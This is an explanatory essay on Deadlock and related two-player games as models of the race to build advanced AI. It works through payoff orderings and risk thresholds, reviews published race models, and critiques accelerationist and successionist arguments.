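# Deadlock in AI competition: actors who prefer racing even if every rival holds back

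## What is Deadlock, and how does it differ from the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken?

In game theory, Deadlock is a two-player game in which each side does best by competing whatever the other side does, and both would rather compete than hold back together. Political scientists took it up in the 1970s and 1980s to describe crises and arms races between states that had no common interest in stopping. It bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and many people would like them to slow down. An actor with Deadlock preferences would turn down a treaty to hold back even if it bound every rival and inspection were perfect. The usual account of AI competition assumes instead that each competitor would hold back if it could be sure that the rest would too.

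### Two players, two choices, four outcomes

Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* defines a game as any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more actors. In the simplest useful example, two AI developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Each can race, which means developing or deploying AI as fast as it can, or restrain itself, which for now means going slower than it could.

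Two developers who can each race or hold back produce four possible outcomes, and each developer ranks all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard letters for the payoffs. A developer gets T ("temptation") if it alone races, R ("reward") if both hold back, P ("punishment") if both race, and S ("sucker") if it alone holds back. This section uses only the letters, because outside the prisoner's dilemma a player may prefer the "punishment" to the "reward". A payoff covers whatever the actor cares about, including profit, national power, safety or the future of humanity, so players need not be selfish. In a game played once, only the order of the payoffs matters, so if T ranks highest, it makes no difference whether it is 3 or 300.

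A choice is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the other player does. Racing is dominant when T > R (racing is better if the rival restrains) and P > S (racing is better if the rival races). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Another outcome can still be better for both players than an equilibrium, meaning that each ranks it higher. Early game theorists found this paradoxical because it means that two irrational players can do better than two rational ones.

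The prisoner's dilemma, which made the paradox famous, has the order T > R > P > S. Each of two prisoners in separate cells does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. Two AI developers with these preferences both race, though both would prefer a joint slowdown.

The stag hunt has the order R > T > P > S. In Oye's (1985) version, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, hunters surround a stag and all eat well if everyone stays in place. If one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter eats lightly, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. No choice is dominant. Everyone restraining and everyone racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on how much the players trust one another.

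Chicken has the order T > R > S > P. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but fears a collision most. An AI developer would have these preferences if it thought that falling behind would be bad but an all-out race would end in disaster. Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one side races while the other gives way. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, judged the game too unstable to model an arms race in which both sides keep competing for years.

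### Deadlock, cell by cell

Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S. With the standard numbers (T = 3, P = 2, R = 1, S = 0) the game looks like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the top left cell, both developers restrain and each gets 1. This is not stable, because either could raise its own payoff to 3 by racing. In the bottom left, A races alone and gets 3, its highest payoff, while B gets 0. B can raise its payoff to 2 by racing too. The top right is the same with the roles reversed. In the bottom right, both race and each gets 2. A developer that switched to restraint would fall to 0, so neither has a reason to switch, and this is the only Nash equilibrium. Both developers do better there than in the top left, so a treaty that moved them from racing to restraint would lower each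 one's payoff by 1.

The players are still rivals. Each would like the other to stop, and neither gets its favourite outcome.

Exchanging the 2s and the 1s turns Deadlock into the prisoner's dilemma without changing how the players behave. Racing is still dominant, and both racing is still the only equilibrium. The exchange reverses the ranking of R and P, but neither player's choice depends on that ranking. A developer deciding alone compares T with R in case its rival restrains, and P with S in case its rival races. It cannot choose between "both race" and "both restrain", because half of each is up to its rival. Two pairs of developers could therefore behave identically for years, with one pair regretting the race as a shared failure and the other content with it because it was what both wanted, or the nearest to it that either could get while the other was free to race too.

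The difference comes out when the game repeats. A standard hope for the prisoner's dilemma is that players who expect to meet again will hold back now for fear of losing cooperation later. Suppose both follow the strategy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls GRIM, which here means restraining until the other side races once and then racing for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Restraining for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Breaking the arrangement is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore lasts only if

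δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, GRIM can sustain mutual restraint if δ, the weight players give to future payoffs, is at least one half. With Deadlock payoffs, δ would have to be at least 2, but it cannot exceed 1. GRIM threatens players with a future in which everyone races, and a player in Deadlock prefers that future to mutual restraint.

There is one exception, though it probably matters little for AI. If racing alone were worth far more than racing together, two Deadlock players could both gain by taking turns as the only racer. With the standard payoffs, taking turns averages 1.5 a round, less than the 2 they get when both race, but with T = 10 it would average 5. Oye points out that reasoning about repeated games assumes each round leaves the next round's payoffs roughly unchanged. That may not hold for AI, since a developer that let its rival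 race alone for a year might not get its turn.

### From a catalogue entry to a diagnosis

Deadlock comes from a 1966 classification by Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, which covered every game with two players, two choices each and no ties in the rankings. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings, but many of these differ only in how the choices or players are labelled. That leaves 78 distinct games, of which 12 are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same situation. Rapoport and Guyer numbered the games but did not name them. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) extends a revised version of the classification beyond the original 78 games.

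Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing used such games to study international crises in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977). They tested models of bargaining against sixteen case studies, according to *The Deterrence Project*. Later writers on arms races, including Downs and colleagues, borrowed their terms. Competition over AI has more in common with an arms race, which can go on for decades, than with a short crisis.

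Oye set out most plainly what Deadlock implies for agreements. Deliberate cooperation is useful only if two conditions hold. The players must prefer restraining together to racing together (R > P), since otherwise they have nothing to gain from cooperating. They must also prefer racing alone to restraining alone (T > S), since otherwise each will restrain without an agreement. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken all meet both conditions, but Deadlock fails the first. One of Oye's examples is a believer in economic self-sufficiency, who prefers tariffs on both sides to free trade on both sides. A promise that the other country will drop its tariffs would not persuade such a person to give up their own, because they did not support tariffs out of fear of foreign ones.

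Oye passed on advice from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". Oye compared it with the rule that medical students who hear hoofbeats should think of horses before zebras. An analyst should establish that the parties have a common interest before asking why they failed to act on it. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, had argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars used them to explain. The advice seems sound, but only as a starting assumption, since seeing two sides compete cannot settle which game they are in, for the reason given above.

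### Why textbooks pass over it

Game theorists have given Deadlock little attention. An archived Wikipedia article, *Deadlock (game theory)*, gives the usual reason, which is that self-interest and mutual benefit coincide, leaving no puzzle to solve. This is reasonable as mathematics, but problems arise when someone applies the game to the real world.

"Mutual benefit" here means benefit to the two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prosecutor gains when both prisoners confess, but the matrix leaves out the prosecutor's payoff. Likewise, two AI developers in a Deadlock may both be better off racing, by their own judgment, while the race harms people who have no say in it, who could be nearly everyone.

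An analyst of a real conflict also has to work out the payoffs, which a textbook simply gives, and the parties may have reasons to hide them. In Deadlock, a player that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival races too, so it gains by encouraging restraint that it has no intention of showing itself. Soviet-American disarmament talks in the mid-1950s show how long a misreading can last. By May 1955 the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, yet the talks failed, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma that better strategy might have solved. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American documents that the United States had not favoured an agreement at the time, which made the game Deadlock. One of the documents, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to the President,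 became fully public only in 1989, more than thirty years after the talks. Evangelista also faulted theories of cooperation for treating each state as a single decision-maker and ignoring domestic pressure for arms. The order of a country's payoffs may depend on which faction is prevailing at home.

A player's order of preferences can also change. Oye describes how American negotiators at the first strategic arms talks (SALT I) tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, hoping to change how the Soviets saw their own interests. A player who ranks P above R because of a mistaken belief about what racing leads to is in Deadlock only as long as the belief lasts.

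### When only one side has Deadlock preferences

The two players can have different preference orders. Snyder and Diesing studied mixed games as well as symmetric ones. Downs and colleagues worked out each side's preferences separately before combining them, and used names such as "prisoners' dilemma" for a single participant's order as well as for a whole game. Naming individual orders this way is also useful for AI. A Deadlock-type actor has racing as its dominant strategy and prefers everyone racing to everyone restraining. A dilemma-type actor, with T > R > P > S, also races unless something binds it, but would prefer everyone to restrain. An assurance-type actor, with R > T and P > S, restrains if it is confident enough that the others will.

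When a Deadlock-type developer, A, faces a dilemma-type developer, B, both race. A gets its second-best outcome and B its third-best, and B would sign a treaty that A refuses. If B is an assurance-type developer instead, it would have restrained opposite someone like itself. But B can work out that A will race, and it races too because it prefers mutual racing to restraining alone (P > S). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to a game where only one player has a dominant choice, and the other player arrives at the same move if it knows the first player's preferences and trusts the first player to act on them. The result is different only if B has chicken's order. Then B would rather fall behind than join an all-out race, so it gives way and A races alone. Snyder and Diesing called this combination Bully.

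Between two actors, one with Deadlock preferences is enough to rule out an agreement that both prefer to racing. Oye also counts cases where only one side has these preferences as Deadlock. Cases with many actors are harder to reason about, since a few holdouts may or may not matter to the rest.

### What "restraint" can mean

Restraint has meant a slower pace in the examples so far, but in arguments about AI it may also mean completely halting some kind of development, or keeping humans in decisions that AI systems could make alone. Each is a separate game with its own T, R, P and S, and the same actor may rank the outcomes differently in each. A government might prefer an all-out race to a worldwide halt, but still prefer that every country, rather than none, keep a human in charge of its nuclear weapons. That government is a Deadlock-type actor about halting and may be a dilemma-type or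 assurance-type actor about delegation. Similarly, a company's refusal to pause is some evidence of how it ranks a pause, but rather weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit on the pace of development. The parties may also disagree about what counts as restraint. Oye notes that the United States and the Soviet Union held markedly different views of what broke the terms of détente, their agreed easing of tensions in the 1970s.

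## When does an AI race become a Deadlock?

Whether a developer has Deadlock preferences depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is, how bad the disaster would be, what it hopes to gain by winning and how much it minds losing. A simple model can put all four factors on one scale. In it, restraint means not building the most powerful kind of AI at all, and racing means trying to build it before the rival does.

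### Four numbers and three games

Let p be the probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster, such as human extinction, that harms both sides equally. A developer values winning without a disaster at W, the rival winning without one at L, and the disaster at D. The value of nobody building is set to zero, so R = 0. The model assumes that a developer racing alone always wins and that the first powerful AI permanently decides the contest.

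A developer that races alone gets W with probability 1 − p and D with probability p:

T = (1 − p)W + pD

If only the rival races, L takes the place of W:

S = (1 − p)L + pD

If both race with equal odds, each expects something halfway between the two:

P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

T exceeds P by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, and P exceeds S by the same amount. So T > P > S as long as winning is better than losing and disaster is not certain. Only the position of R can change. The developer has stag hunt preferences if R is above T, prisoner's dilemma preferences if R is between T and P, and Deadlock preferences if R is between P and S.

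Suppose W = 10, L = −4 and D = −90, so that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The payoffs become T = 10 − 100p, P = 3 − 93p and S = −4 − 86p. At three levels of risk they look like this:

| Risk of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 0 | 2.1 | −4.9 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 5.0 | 0 | −1.7 | −8.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10.0 | 0 | −15.6 | −21.2 | Stag hunt |

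P equals R when p is 3/93, or about 3.2%, and T equals R when p is 10%. Two such developers are in a Deadlock when p is below 3.2%, a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 3.2% and 10%, and a stag hunt when it is above 10%. These boundaries depend only on the ratios between W, L and D, so multiplying all three by a thousand would not move them.

Deadlock arises when p, the risk of disaster, is low. Safety research that lowered p could therefore move two developers from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma and then to Deadlock. They would have less reason to agree on a halt because they would have less to fear from a race. That might be reasonable, but p, W, L and D are the developers' own estimates, and other people who would share in the disaster might estimate them very differently.

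### Changing one number at a time

Changing one of the assumptions moves the boundaries a long way. In the table, a developer is Deadlock-type below the first percentage, dilemma-type between the two, and assurance-type above the second.

| Assumption changed | Deadlock-type below | Dilemma-type up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 10% |
| Developer has an 80% chance of winning | 7.4% | 10% |
| Developer has a 20% chance of winning | never | 10% |
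| Nobody building is worth −20 | 24.7% | 30% |
| Disaster is worth −10 | 23.1% | 50% |
| Disaster is worth 0 | any risk below 100% | – |
| Losing is worth −10 | never | 10% |
| Losing is worth 5 | 7.7% | 10% |

A developer's odds of winning affect whether it prefers a race to a joint halt. A leader with an 80% chance of winning a two-sided race values that race at 7.2 − 97.2p, where p is the risk, and this is above zero for any risk below 7.4%. The same race is worth −1.2 − 88.8p to the laggard, which is never above zero. At a risk of 5%, the leader would refuse a halt that the laggard would sign. With these values for winning and losing, a developer with less than about a 29% chance of winning never prefers the race to a joint halt, however safe the technology is. The laggard still races if nothing binds it, because it would win if it raced alone.

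Some people think going without advanced AI would itself be a heavy loss, for example because it might cure diseases. If the payoff when nobody builds is −20 instead of 0, a developer prefers the race at any risk below 24.7%. Below 18.6%, S is also higher than R, so the developer would rather lose to its rival than have nobody build.

A halt might also be temporary. Suppose the two developers wait until safety research has lowered the risk from p to p′, and then race. Joint restraint is now worth 3 − 93p′ minus the loss from waiting, so the developers prefer to race at once only if that loss is greater than 93(p − p′). Lowering the risk from 20% to 5% is worth about 14 on this scale, more than a safe victory, so only an actor who considered delay very harmful would refuse to wait. Refusing a permanent ban is therefore weak evidence that someone would refuse a pause of a few years.

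**The badness of disaster.** If D = 0, the developer regards disaster as no worse than nobody building, possibly because it would not count the replacement of humans by AI as a loss. It then has Deadlock preferences at every risk below 100%. Even at a 99% risk, it values racing alone at 0.1, racing together at 0.03, a joint halt at 0 and losing at −0.04. Better evidence about the danger does not change this developer's ranking, but it might well change the ranking of a developer with D = −90.

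**The badness of losing.** The boundary of Deadlock depends on L, while the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt does not, because L does not enter into T or R. If losing is as bad as winning is good, an even race is worth zero when there is no risk and less than zero when there is any, so the Deadlock range disappears. If the developer would be fairly content with a rival's victory (L = 5), the range extends to 7.7%. So, other things being equal, a politician who says that losing to a foreign power would be a calamity is a better prospect for a treaty than one who is relaxed about losing, because the first may race just as hard but has more to gain from calling the race off.

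**Risk that rises with competition.** The model uses the same p for a lone developer and for two competing ones. This probably understates the risk of a race, since rivals in a hurry may cut corners. Suppose the risk is 2% if one developer builds alone but 10% if both race. Then T = 8, R = 0, S = −5.7 and P = −6.3, so the game is chicken. If the risk of a two-sided race is 6% instead, P is −2.6 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whether P is above R depends on the risk of the actual race, and a developer that judges this risk by its own careful plans may get it wrong.

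### Six orders in which racing always pays

Deadlock in the strict sense is only one order of preference, but actors with certain other orders would also refuse to hold back. Racing is dominant when T > R and P > S, and six of the 24 possible orders meet both conditions.

| Order | Favourite outcome | Prefers a joint race to a joint halt? | Prefers losing to nobody building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T > R > P > S (prisoner's dilemma) | Building alone | No | No |
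| T > P > R > S (Deadlock) | Building alone | Yes | No |
| T > P > S > R | Building alone | Yes | Yes |
| P > T > R > S | Everyone building | Yes | No |
| P > T > S > R | Everyone building | Yes | Yes |
| P > S > T > R | Everyone building | Yes | Yes |

Racing is dominant for an actor under six possible orders of the four payoffs. Only one of these, the prisoner's dilemma, ranks mutual restraint (R) above mutual racing (P). An actor with any of the other five is Deadlock-type and would lose by a joint halt, so the case for a treaty depends entirely on the actor having the prisoner's dilemma order. That order isn't necessarily rare, since there is no reason to assume the six are equally likely.

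The five Deadlock-type orders cover actors with different aims. If T is highest, the actor is a competitor who wants its rivals to stop. An example would be a company that expects large profits from being the only supplier of advanced AI. It might support restrictions on other companies while opposing any on itself. If P is highest, the actor is a believer who wants everyone to build, perhaps because several developers would deliver the benefits sooner or stop any one of them from becoming too powerful. A believer gains nothing from a rival's restraint and might even help the rival build.

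The model with W, L, D and p produces competitors but no believers, because it treats a joint race only as an even chance of winning or losing. To produce a believer, the model would need to include a benefit from having two builders. At a risk of 1%, that benefit would have to be worth about 7, or seven tenths of a victory, to raise P above T.

An actor with S > R would rather lose than have nobody build. Of all Deadlock-type actors, it has the least reason to accept a deal in which both sides give up AI. It would prefer a rule that stopped only itself to such a deal, because the rival would still build. For instance, if it values waiting at −20 and the risk is 15%, T is −5, P about −11, S about −17 and R −20. The actor expects every outcome to leave it worse off than today, and a joint halt to be the worst.

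### Why most models leave Deadlock out

Published models of AI competition usually assume that joint restraint has a higher payoff than a joint race. The reasons for this assumption vary between models, as do the actors to whom the conclusions apply.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early example, a model in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as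 a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 1 and reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

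Some team always builds an AI in this model, so restraint means taking precautions, and the model cannot represent someone who dreads the outcome in which nobody builds. For any enmity e from 0 to 1, every team does better when all teams take full precautions than when all cut corners. For two evenly matched teams, a safe contest is worth 1 − e/2 to each, which falls below the value of a disaster only if e exceeds 2. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but leave it outside the paper's scope. Teams that hated each other enough would have a reason to prefer a reckless race that is unrelated to enthusiasm for AI.

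The assumption that restraint has no downside has the same effect in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Two countries each choose either an accelerated pace or a slower baseline pace, which represents restraint. Whatever they choose, exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk.

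If both countries keep to the baseline pace, each has an even chance of being first and expects (A + B)/2. If both accelerate, the odds are still even, but each expects (A + B)/2 − c. R is therefore higher than P by c. Because Abraham and colleagues take c to be positive, no choice of A and B can produce a Deadlock. Let x be the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller.

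The RAND report's appendix calls a negative c "implausible" because it would mean that uncontrolled AGI benefited both countries. That is reasonable if c represents only the risk of catastrophe. But the payoffs don't include any benefit from getting AGI sooner. If c were the net harm from speed, meaning the risk minus the value of earlier benefits, someone could think it was negative without thinking that uncontrolled AGI would be beneficial.

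A longer version of the RAND model could allow a Deadlock. Development proceeds in rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and the countries gain something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If the chance of AGI not arriving is 90% in every round, the countries expect nine rounds without it. They would then prefer the joint race to joint restraint if each gained more than c/9 extra per round from accelerating together. Whether this would be a full Deadlock also depends on what a country gains by accelerating alone. Abraham and colleagues concentrate on the opposite case, in which countries gain more from the slower pace in the meantime, which helps to sustain cooperation.

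In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, restraint is a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each pause or race. The paper sorts the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
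- In "Trust", both pausing and both racing are stable.
- In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- In "Preemption", a race is the only stable outcome.

According to a footnote, "Preemption" includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it. The prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock have the same equilibrium, so sorting games by their stable outcomes cannot distinguish them. The paper's payoff formula rules Deadlock out. Under that formula, one state still wins the full prize after a joint moratorium, with the same odds as before and no risk of disaster, so a joint moratorium is better for both states than a race.

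The paper puts the risk of disaster from a racing state at 15% and values a safe victory at 1. Between equals in a winner-takes-all contest, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state. A joint race is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, where C is how many times worse a disaster is than a safe victory is good, so the pause is better even if C is 0. If the pause instead meant that nobody ever got superintelligence, and that outcome was worth 0, both states would prefer to race whenever C was below about 2.8.

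The same assumption explains why Roussel and colleagues find the leader more willing to pause than the laggard, while in the model with W, L, D and p the leader is more likely to refuse. If a pause preserves the odds, the leader keeps its lead and can probably win safely later, whereas a halt that cancels the contest takes away a prize the leader was likely to win. Anyone proposing a moratorium to a leading country or company would therefore need to settle what happens when it ends.

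*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In this game, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Because cooperation ranks first on growth, the game excludes Deadlock for any government that judges outcomes by growth. Many who favour a race would dispute that ranking, since they expect growth to come from building faster.

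*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats security as the deciding value and argues that states choosing whether to build superintelligence face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In its example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone, where holding back means not pursuing a superintelligence project. The paper takes two premises from people who argue for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. It reasons from these that a race invites a preventive attack by the rival, raises the risk of losing control of the technology, and concentrates power dangerously inside the winning country.

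A state that wants only to survive is no safer after winning than if nobody had built superintelligence, so W is about 0. T is then negative at any risk above zero, and R is the highest payoff, which rules out both the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock. Katzke and Futerman present this as an argument from the racers' own premises, and it is a good reply to someone who would race purely in self-defence. It does not apply to a government that wants superintelligence for prosperity or dominance, because W is then well above 0.

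Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, work in a similar way, starting from what they take to be the racers' own view and revising it step by step. Racing means shaping AI development mainly around reaching AGI before others do, and restraint means not doing so. Their payoffs change over four tables:

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
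| After counting the catastrophic risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate the rest | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The argument moves from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and joint restraint (R) is above a joint race (P) at every stage. But one argument for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out is that it is better to receive the benefits of AGI sooner. Somebody persuaded mainly by this could well rank P above R, and the first table would then misstate their view. The later steps might still change their mind, since a high enough risk puts P below R, but those steps would have to lower P further than the tables suggest.

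### A model with room for Deadlock

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have published models that do not assume a ranking of P and R. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each improve their technology at a fixed speed until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops, so the firms face a coordination problem.

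In both the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. The games differ in whether the firms would rather both stop or both continue. Suppose a year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10%, and a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 6%. Whatever the rival does, the firm wants to continue as long as the yearly risk of disaster is below 10%. But when both continue, each gains only about 4%, so they prefer this to stopping together only if the risk is below 4%. The situation is therefore a Deadlock when the risk is below 4% and a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 4% and 10%.

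In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose a speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Restraint here means "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety does.

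A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. Firms that advance together therefore both earn more. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits, and λ the constant risk per period that would do as much damage to the value of a race as the actual, changing risk does. For two firms starting level with each other and with safety, the value of each course, relative to current profits, is:

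- pacing together for ever: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing together for ever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing together is worth more than pacing when λ < (1 − g)(α − β), that is, when the danger is smaller than the extra growth in profits that the firms get by racing. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, pacing is worth 0.40. Racing is worth about 0.43 if λ is 0.3 and about 0.34 if λ is 0.9. The two are equal when λ is 0.5.

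Below that cutoff, both firms earn more from racing than from pacing. Permanent pacing cannot last, because either firm could abandon it and do at least as well as in a joint race, whatever the other did next. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing for ever is the only possible outcome, even when they can make threats and promises based on past behaviour. With less discounting, they might earn more in total by having one firm go ahead while the other stands still than they would by both racing, much as two Deadlock players can sometimes gain by taking turns.

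Two assumptions allow Deadlock in this model. The first is that a firm's own progress helps it more than a rival's progress hurts it (α exceeds β). If the two effects were equal, the cutoff would be zero and firms would not prefer a joint race at any level of risk. The second is that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about society's losses would be easier to hold to a safe pace. The firms in the model are always competitors rather than believers, since each would earn most if its rival stood still.

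In the simpler model, a lower p pushes developers towards Deadlock, but faster safety research has a different effect here. A higher g makes a race less dangerous, but it also lets firms that pace go faster, so they have less to gain by racing. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions about risk, the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety progress never enlarges the range in which firms insist on racing and can shrink it. The two results are compatible because developers in the simpler model can only build or not build. Safety research is more likely to make a joint slowdown attractive if development can continue during the slowdown as safety improves.

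At intermediate risk, from 0.5 to 1 in the example, both firms prefer pacing, but pacing and racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up, so it gains little by cheating. If new capabilities instead stay hidden inside a firm for some time before release, it can cheat and build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk never rises high enough to deter racing on its own, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. In that case, rules that make firms disclose their internal progress could sustain a slowdown that both firms want. Below the lower cutoff for risk, pacing fails no matter how short the delay is.

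## Why would someone want AI built fast whatever rivals do?

Some people would want AI built fast even if every rival disappeared. A few believe that technological progress is good in itself, or that machines would be worthy heirs to humanity. Others argue that people are dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, so delay means more deaths. In the model with W, L, D and p, these views can move an actor towards Deadlock by making a disaster seem less bad to them, lowering the value they place on nobody building, or adding a benefit they see in everyone building.

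### Acceleration as a good in itself

Accelerationism began in philosophy. Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism and technology as a single self-reinforcing process, since markets pay for better machines and better machines extend the market. *Machinic Desire* (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of human resources. *Meltdown* (1994) contains the line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", which Land did not mean as a warning. A reader who agrees has little reason to count human extinction as a loss, so D would be around zero. But Land gives human decisions so little influence over the outcome that it is hard to infer a full order of preferences from these texts.

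Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more cheerful and practical version that started on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that this was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then started a chip company, Extropic. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which Verdon wrote with another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, rests the case on thermodynamics. The argument has four steps:

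1. Matter driven by an outside source of energy tends, under some conditions, to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate more of it. The physicist Jeremy England proposed this as part of an explanation of how life began.
2. Living things dissipate energy well, intelligent ones do it better, and industrial civilisations better still.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
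4. People should go along with this tendency, and building AI quickly is the best way to do so.

The first three steps describe what tends to happen, and the fourth says what people ought to do. David Hume pointed out that facts alone do not imply an "ought", and thermodynamics does not supply the missing premise about value. For example, a forest fire dissipates energy quickly, but that is not a reason to start one. The third step is also doubtful, because a tendency of driven matter under certain conditions does not show that the fastest-growing path is the most likely one for a civilisation.

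A supporter could add a premise about value in at least two ways. The first is that energy use and economic growth have mostly gone along with longer and richer lives, so anyone who cares about welfare has some reason to want more of both. This argument is respectable, but it no longer relies on thermodynamics, and someone who cares about welfare must also count the risk of disaster. The second is that societies that stop growing may lose out to those that continue, so people who want their values to last need to keep up. But nobody would fall behind if everyone slowed down together, so a person moved only by this argument is not a Deadlock-type actor.

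Other parts of e/acc do point to Deadlock. Verdon and Bayeslord disclaim any special allegiance to biological life, which makes machines replacing humans less of a disaster in their view. They also want many competing builders instead of one, so they rank everyone racing (P) above racing alone (T), which makes them believers rather than competitors. They want many builders partly because they fear whoever would control AI if only a few could build it.

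Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, wrote the movement's most widely read text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and listed both Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. Counting those deaths puts R, the value of joint restraint, well below zero. The manifesto does not estimate how many there would be or compare them with the deaths an AI disaster would cause, which Andreessen evidently puts at about zero. He argued in an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), that the idea that AI will decide to kill people is a category error because AI is not alive and has no motives.

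With R that low and p near zero, Deadlock follows without any argument from physics. In the same essay, Andreessen says that American companies, large and small, should be free to build as fast as they can, and that the West must not let China win. He is therefore a believer with regard to American firms but a competitor with regard to China. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in backing Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI laws.

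### Machines as heirs

Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. In *Robot* (1999), he expected the machines to displace humans fairly soon. He advised people to give the machines every advantage and to bow out when humans could no longer contribute.

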